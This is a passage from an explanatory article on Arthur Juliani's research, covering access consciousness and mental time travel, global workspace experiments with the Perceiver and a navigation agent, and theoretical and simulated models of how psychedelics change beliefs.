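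This means that a remedy can work for a reason other than its direct effect on the weights. It doesn't refute Juliani and Ash's account, because their agents chose from a short list of actions and had no σ. Grieco and colleagues conclude that σ alone can explain the success of several remedies, but the comparison behind that conclusion used only one simulated task.

They also trained a simulated robot arm to reach targets, then locked one of its joints and continued training. Resetting σ to its original value helped the arm adapt. On a real arm, the policy trained with this reset scored an average of 0.045 over 50 targets, where higher is better, while the policies trained without it scored between −0.013 and −0.009. The difference was statistically significant, but the team tested only one trained policy per method on the real arm, so the result doesn't show how much the benefit would vary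 between training runs.

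## Theories of consciousness and models of mental disorder

Many of the agents Juliani has worked with need millions of steps to learn what a person picks up in minutes. In a 2022 paper on consciousness and intelligence, Juliani and colleagues proposed that part of this gap exists because the agents lack abilities that several theories attribute to consciousness. They began with science fiction films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Her*, in which machines that become aware are also very intelligent. Such films rarely explain why awareness and intelligence should go together.

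The answer depends on what "conscious" and "intelligent" mean. The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience feels like, from access consciousness, which is the information a being is aware of and can report or use. The pain of a toothache is phenomenal, while being able to tell the dentist which tooth hurts and to chew on the other side involves access consciousness.

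Juliani and colleagues limited their claim to access consciousness. They relied on David Chalmers's thought experiment about "zombies", imaginary beings that behave exactly like people but feel nothing. If such beings are possible, feeling isn't what makes behavior intelligent. It is much harder to imagine a being that acts like a person but can't retain or use information. This choice led them to leave out integrated information theory, a theory of phenomenal consciousness that makes few predictions about behavior.

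They adopted the AI researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence as how efficiently a learner turns experience, knowledge and built-in structure into new skills. By this definition, if two people reach the same standard at chess, one after 100 games and the other after 10,000, the first is more intelligent, provided neither had a head start. A program that needs millions of games to play brilliantly may score badly.

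Inborn advantages in learning are hard to measure. Children learn sign language much faster than chimpanzees, but if humans have an inborn disposition for language, that accounts for part of the difference. Juliani and colleagues followed Chollet in accepting basic knowledge of objects, actions, numbers and space as a reasonable starting point.

### Three theories and one ability

They then took one function from each of three theories. Global workspace theory is about selecting and sharing information. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) explains it using a well-known experiment in which many people watching a video of a ball game failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking among the players. According to the theory, specialized processes in the brain work in parallel and compete for a small shared workspace, which broadcasts the winning information to the rest of the brain. Viewers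 can miss the gorilla because information about it loses that competition. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) contrasts this with a system whose parts exchange information in pairs, with no shared space.

Information generation theory, from Kanai and others, holds that people are aware of a model their brain generates, which the senses normally keep in line with the world. In dreams, the model runs without sensory input. One piece of evidence comes from a patient with brain damage who couldn't report seeing a mail slot but could still post a letter through it accurately. When researchers removed the slot from view before the patient acted, the patient failed, which suggests that the patient had no lasting internal model of the slot.

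Attention schema theory, from Michael Graziano and others, holds that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, and that awareness is the content of that model. When someone looks at an apple, attention supplies its color and shape, and the model adds that they are looking at it. The brain can use this model to control attention, for example by redirecting it.

Juliani and colleagues argued that all three are needed for mental time travel, the psychologist Endel Tulving's term for projecting oneself into a remembered or imagined episode and taking part in it. In their example, someone who has played volleyball at the beach and basketball at the gym imagines playing volleyball at the gym. The table extends this example to the four levels of experience they distinguish.

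| Level | What the learner can draw on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct experience | What is happening now | Playing volleyball at the beach |
| Replay | Past episodes | Going over that game afterwards |
| Preplay | Possible actions in the present setting and task | Standing at the beach net and imagining a shorter serve |
| Mental time travel | Possible settings and tasks, including new ones | Imagining volleyball at the gym before ever playing there |

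Replaying memories of beach volleyball can improve a player's serve, but those memories don't include a gym. By imagining the game indoors, the player can realize that the ceiling will stop high balls and that diving will hurt. The generative model produces the imagined scene. The workspace holds the rules from one memory and the gym from another, and keeps out the player's actual surroundings. The attention schema lets the player know that the game is imaginary and concentrate on the parts that matter.

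The paper also predicts how agents with only some of these components would behave. An agent with only a generative model and a workspace should be capable of a strong form of preplay, but adapt poorly to needs it doesn't have yet. An agent with only a workspace and an attention schema should adjust quickly to new situations, but need far more real experience because it can't generate simulated experience.

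Animals seem to reach different levels. When rats rest, their place cells replay past routes, often much faster than the rats ran them and sometimes backwards. In a 2008 experiment, great apes passed over a small immediate reward to choose a tool that would get them a better reward up to an hour later. Juliani and colleagues counted this as advanced preplay. They thought it was possibly also a basic form of mental time travel, but no one could check what the apes were imagining. Juliani's dual-stream agent, which trained on routes its network generated, would probably reach preplay at most.

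Juliani and his colleagues suggested that mental time travel in the real world could serve as a kind of Turing test for access consciousness. Passing would be strong evidence that a system has access consciousness, but failing would be only weak evidence that it doesn't.

### How strong is the link?

They answered the opening question with a qualified yes. They argued that if a machine had general intelligence of a kind that people would recognize, it would function largely as conscious people do, though people may never be able to tell whether a machine has feelings.

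Part of this "yes" follows from the definitions. Juliani and colleagues first define intelligence as efficient learning, but by the conclusion a generally intelligent being must also learn from "possible environments and possible selves", which is close to a description of mental time travel. Tulving's definition already requires travelers to know that they are traveling, so the ability unsurprisingly needs a model of oneself. It remains an open question whether a machine could learn just as efficiently without one, and the paper includes no experiment on this.

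In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth rejects the link, arguing that consciousness differs from intelligence and isn't mainly about what a system does. He means phenomenal consciousness, which a system has if there is something it is like to be that system. Juliani and colleagues set phenomenal consciousness aside, so both positions could be true of a machine that has full access consciousness but feels nothing.

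The restriction therefore protects the paper's claim, but it leaves unanswered whether the machine feels anything, which is presumably what viewers of *Her* want to know. The restriction also depends on Block's distinction between access and phenomenal consciousness, which some supporters of workspace and attention schema theory dispute. If they are right, the two can't be separated so clearly, and Seth's objection applies again.

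Intelligence could also be evidence of consciousness without being the same thing. *To build conscious machines, focus on general intelligence* is about how to tell whether an animal or machine is conscious and, as its title indicates, relates that question to general intelligence.

The paper's judgment that AI learns inefficiently was easy to defend in 2022, because image-recognition and Go systems needed millions or even billions of examples. But Juliani and colleagues noted that the language model GPT-3 could already adapt to some new language tasks without explicit training for them. Models have become far more capable since, so the judgment may no longer hold.

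A model's success on an unfamiliar task challenges the 2022 argument. If models can succeed without anything like an attention schema, then agents may not need all three systems to learn new skills quickly. The argument would still hold if training had produced equivalents of those systems inside the models, which can't be determined from a score. Success also doesn't test for access consciousness, and it measures only part of Chollet's ratio because it doesn't account for the huge amount of training the model has had.

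Juliani's publication list has no titles about AI risk or alignment, but it omits the October 2025 embodiment paper, which covers how agents could learn to care for others.

### Building a workspace

Juliani has tested global workspace theory more directly than the other two theories. In *The Perceiver Architecture is a Functional Global Workspace* (2022), Juliani, Kanai and Sasai examined the Perceiver, a neural network that other researchers had designed for general machine learning. A mechanism called cross-attention controls what information enters and leaves the network's small internal store. Self-attention lets the items in the store affect one another, so the network can revise the store's contents.

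The team compared the full network with three versions that lacked one or both mechanisms. In the simplest task, the network named a digit in one quarter of an image. In another, it named the digit from two steps earlier. During testing, the researchers sometimes moved the digit to a different quarter or added a paler digit as a distraction, neither of which occurred in training. The hardest task began with an instruction, such as "SUM", followed by marks showing which quarters mattered. If the digits 7 and 6 then appeared in the marked quarters, the right answer was 13. The table gives average accuracy.

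| Task | Full Perceiver | Cross-attention only | Self-attention only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the digit | 97% | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Digit moved | 93% | 98% | 8% | 6% |
| Distraction added | 74% | 91% | 83% | 75% |
| Recall from two steps earlier | 96% | 87% | 96% | 94% |
| Recall, digit moved | 69% | 71% | 21% | 22% |
| Recall, distraction added | 72% | 32% | 32% | 51% |
| Follow the instruction | 56% | 56% | 2% | 3% |

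Cross-attention matters, since the versions without it failed when the digit moved. The case for self-attention is weaker. Juliani and colleagues concluded that the hardest task needs both mechanisms because only the full network beat chance, but in their table the version with cross-attention alone scored the same 56%. The results for recall with a distraction are also puzzling, because the full network reportedly did significantly better than the version that scored 51% but not the one with self-attention alone, which scored 32%. The paper also gives the number of runs as five in one place and seven in another. Some of the figures are probably wrong, so the claim that a workspace needs both mechanisms remains unproven.

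Juliani's website says this proposal is about the Transformer, the design behind most language models. The Perceiver is related to the Transformer, but the difference matters because an ordinary Transformer has no separate workspace that collects information and makes it available to other modules, and doesn't feed its internal state back into itself, as *Design and evaluation of a global workspace agent* (Dossa, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2024) explains.

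Dossa's team, which included Juliani, built an agent to meet the four workspace criteria that Patrick Butlin and others had published in 2023. The agent needed specialized modules working in parallel, a workspace with limited capacity and selective attention, a broadcast back to all the modules, and attention that depends on what the workspace already holds. Juliani contributed to the methods and helped edit the paper.

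The agent moved through 3D scans of real buildings to find an object by its sound, such as a dripping sink. The sound could stop early, so the agent might have to remember what it was looking for. One module processed images and another processed sound. At each step, an attention mechanism combined their output with the current contents of working memory, and the agent sent the updated memory back to both modules. A comparison agent had the same two modules and a memory, but it had no attention mechanism and didn't send the memory back to the modules. Both agents learned by imitating a program that already had the route, using a dataset of 500,000 steps.

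The workspace agent succeeded about 80% of the time at almost every memory size. The comparison agent got above 60% and was less reliable when its memory was small, but caught up as the memory grew. An earlier agent had managed only 25%, but it learned by reinforcement learning and both new ones learned by imitation, so that gap isn't evidence for the workspace.

The researchers also trained small networks to identify the target's category from the agent's working memory. The networks did this well while the sound played, but accuracy dropped sharply for both agents once it stopped. This fits poorly with the theory, in which a workspace keeps information available after its source has gone. Attention was also less flexible than expected. Agents with small memories shifted attention between sight and sound, while those with the largest memories mostly settled on a pattern at the start.

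Dossa and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy to test memory capacity properly. They also considered whether a workspace brings little advantage, or whether the four criteria miss whatever makes it useful in the brain. They thought the second more likely because evolution has preserved workspace-like activity despite the energy it uses. That is a reasonable guess, but their experiment doesn't support it over the first possibility.

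*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* describes how researchers in 2026 added a workspace to already trained language models. The workspace selects items from a model's store of earlier text, combines them and broadcasts the result back to the whole store.

### Rigid and flexible beliefs

Juliani's psychiatric papers also treat the mind as building a model of the world, and they describe mental disorder as a fault in that model. *Deep CANALs* (2024) and ALBUS (2025) are theoretical, and the paper on serotonin receptors reports a simulation. Other researchers have run trials of psychedelic therapy in patients, with promising results, but those trials test whether patients improve and don't establish whether any of these explanations is right.

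According to the REBUS theory, short for "relaxed beliefs under psychedelics", these drugs loosen the brain's high-level expectations so that new evidence can change them. *Uncovering Psychedelics*, a 2025 review, says the supporting evidence is preliminary and comes mainly from brain scans. The CANAL model builds on REBUS by treating mental disorders as beliefs and habits that have become too entrenched, like a deep channel cut by water. *The entropic brain today* says that some of the further claims about how therapy reverses this entrenchment are speculative.

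In *Deep CANALs*, Juliani, Safron and Kanai used ideas from deep learning to separate two processes that the original model had combined. Inference is how the brain settles on an interpretation in the moment, while learning changes the connections that shape later interpretations. *Neural Geometrodynamics, Complexity, and Plasticity* summarizes the difference as one between fast brain activity and slower changes. Either process can be too rigid or too flexible. For example, suppose someone tends to read an unanswered message as rejection:

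| Process | Too rigid | Too flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Sees rejection even when there is an obvious innocent reason | Keeps switching between explanations and can't settle on one |
| Learning | Still expects rejection after years of friendly replies | Changes their whole view of a friend after one late reply |

Rigid learning resembles the plasticity loss that Juliani studied in artificial agents. The distinction also affects treatment, because a drug that loosens beliefs might help people whose beliefs are too rigid but harm those whose beliefs are already unstable. Juliani and his coauthors used the distinction to predict which problems psychedelic therapy could help and which form of therapy might suit each person. Clinicians cannot choose treatments on this basis until researchers can measure the two kinds of rigidity separately in patients.

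Safron, Juliani and their coauthors proposed that psychedelics can strengthen beliefs as well as loosen them, depending on the dose and the circumstances. Their theory, ALBUS (short for "altered beliefs under psychedelics"), challenges the assumption that the drugs only loosen beliefs. It could explain why some people come away from a psychedelic experience with a powerful sense of insight and others with a delusion. Allowing for both effects also makes the theory harder to test, since either result could fit unless researchers predict in advance which one a given dose will produce.

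### Simulating two serotonin receptors

In *A dual-receptor model of serotonergic psychedelics*, Juliani, Chelu and colleagues (2024) simulated how psychedelics such as LSD and psilocybin might change beliefs. These drugs activate several of the receptors through which serotonin affects brain cells. Many cells in the prefrontal cortex have both 5-HT2a receptors, which excite them, and 5-HT1a receptors, which inhibit them.

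The model represents beliefs as a landscape in which brain activity tends to roll downhill, so a deep valley is a belief that is hard to leave. Activating 5-HT2a receptors adds noise to the landscape, which can push activity out of a valley. Activating 5-HT1a receptors smooths the landscape, which makes the valleys shallower. The simulated brain then learns to bring its landscape closer to a target that represents the world as it is.

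The team measured the remaining error with KL divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. In one common form, with p for the true probabilities and q for the believed ones, it is:

D = Σ p(x) · log(p(x) / q(x))

For example, suppose half of unanswered messages are rejections, but someone believes that 90% are. The error, calculated with natural logarithms, is about 0.51. If the belief falls to 70%, the error drops to 0.09. In the model, a drug's benefit is how much more the error falls with the drug than through learning without it. If the belief would otherwise have fallen only to 85%, leaving an error of 0.34, the benefit is 0.25.

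The error can also rise before it falls. If the belief first climbs to 95%, the error rises from 0.51 to 0.83. The model measures the distress of the experience as the sum of all such increases, here 0.32.

In the simulations, drugs that activated both receptors worked better and caused less distress than drugs that activated only one, according to a summary of the preprint. This fits the promising results of LSD, psilocybin and DMT, which all act on both. The team also suggests looking for better treatments among drugs that favor 5-HT1a. One such drug, 5-MeO-DMT, is known for very intense experiences, which Juliani and colleagues attribute to the high doses people take. They therefore recommend exploring more balanced relatives, such as 5-MeO-MIPT, which might work at lower doses.

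The "distress" in these results comes from the model's assumption that prediction errors are unpleasant, not from people's reports. The drug 2C-B is harder for the model to explain, because it acts mainly on 5-HT2a but people usually tolerate it well. The team suggests that usual doses are too low to produce much of a 5-HT2a effect, and that 2C-B's pleasant effects come from another receptor, 5-HT2c. That may be correct, but the simulation can't test it because the model doesn't include 5-HT2c. A trial could test the main prediction directly by comparing drugs with different balances of 5-HT2a and 5-HT1a activity and recording both distress during the session and later improvement.
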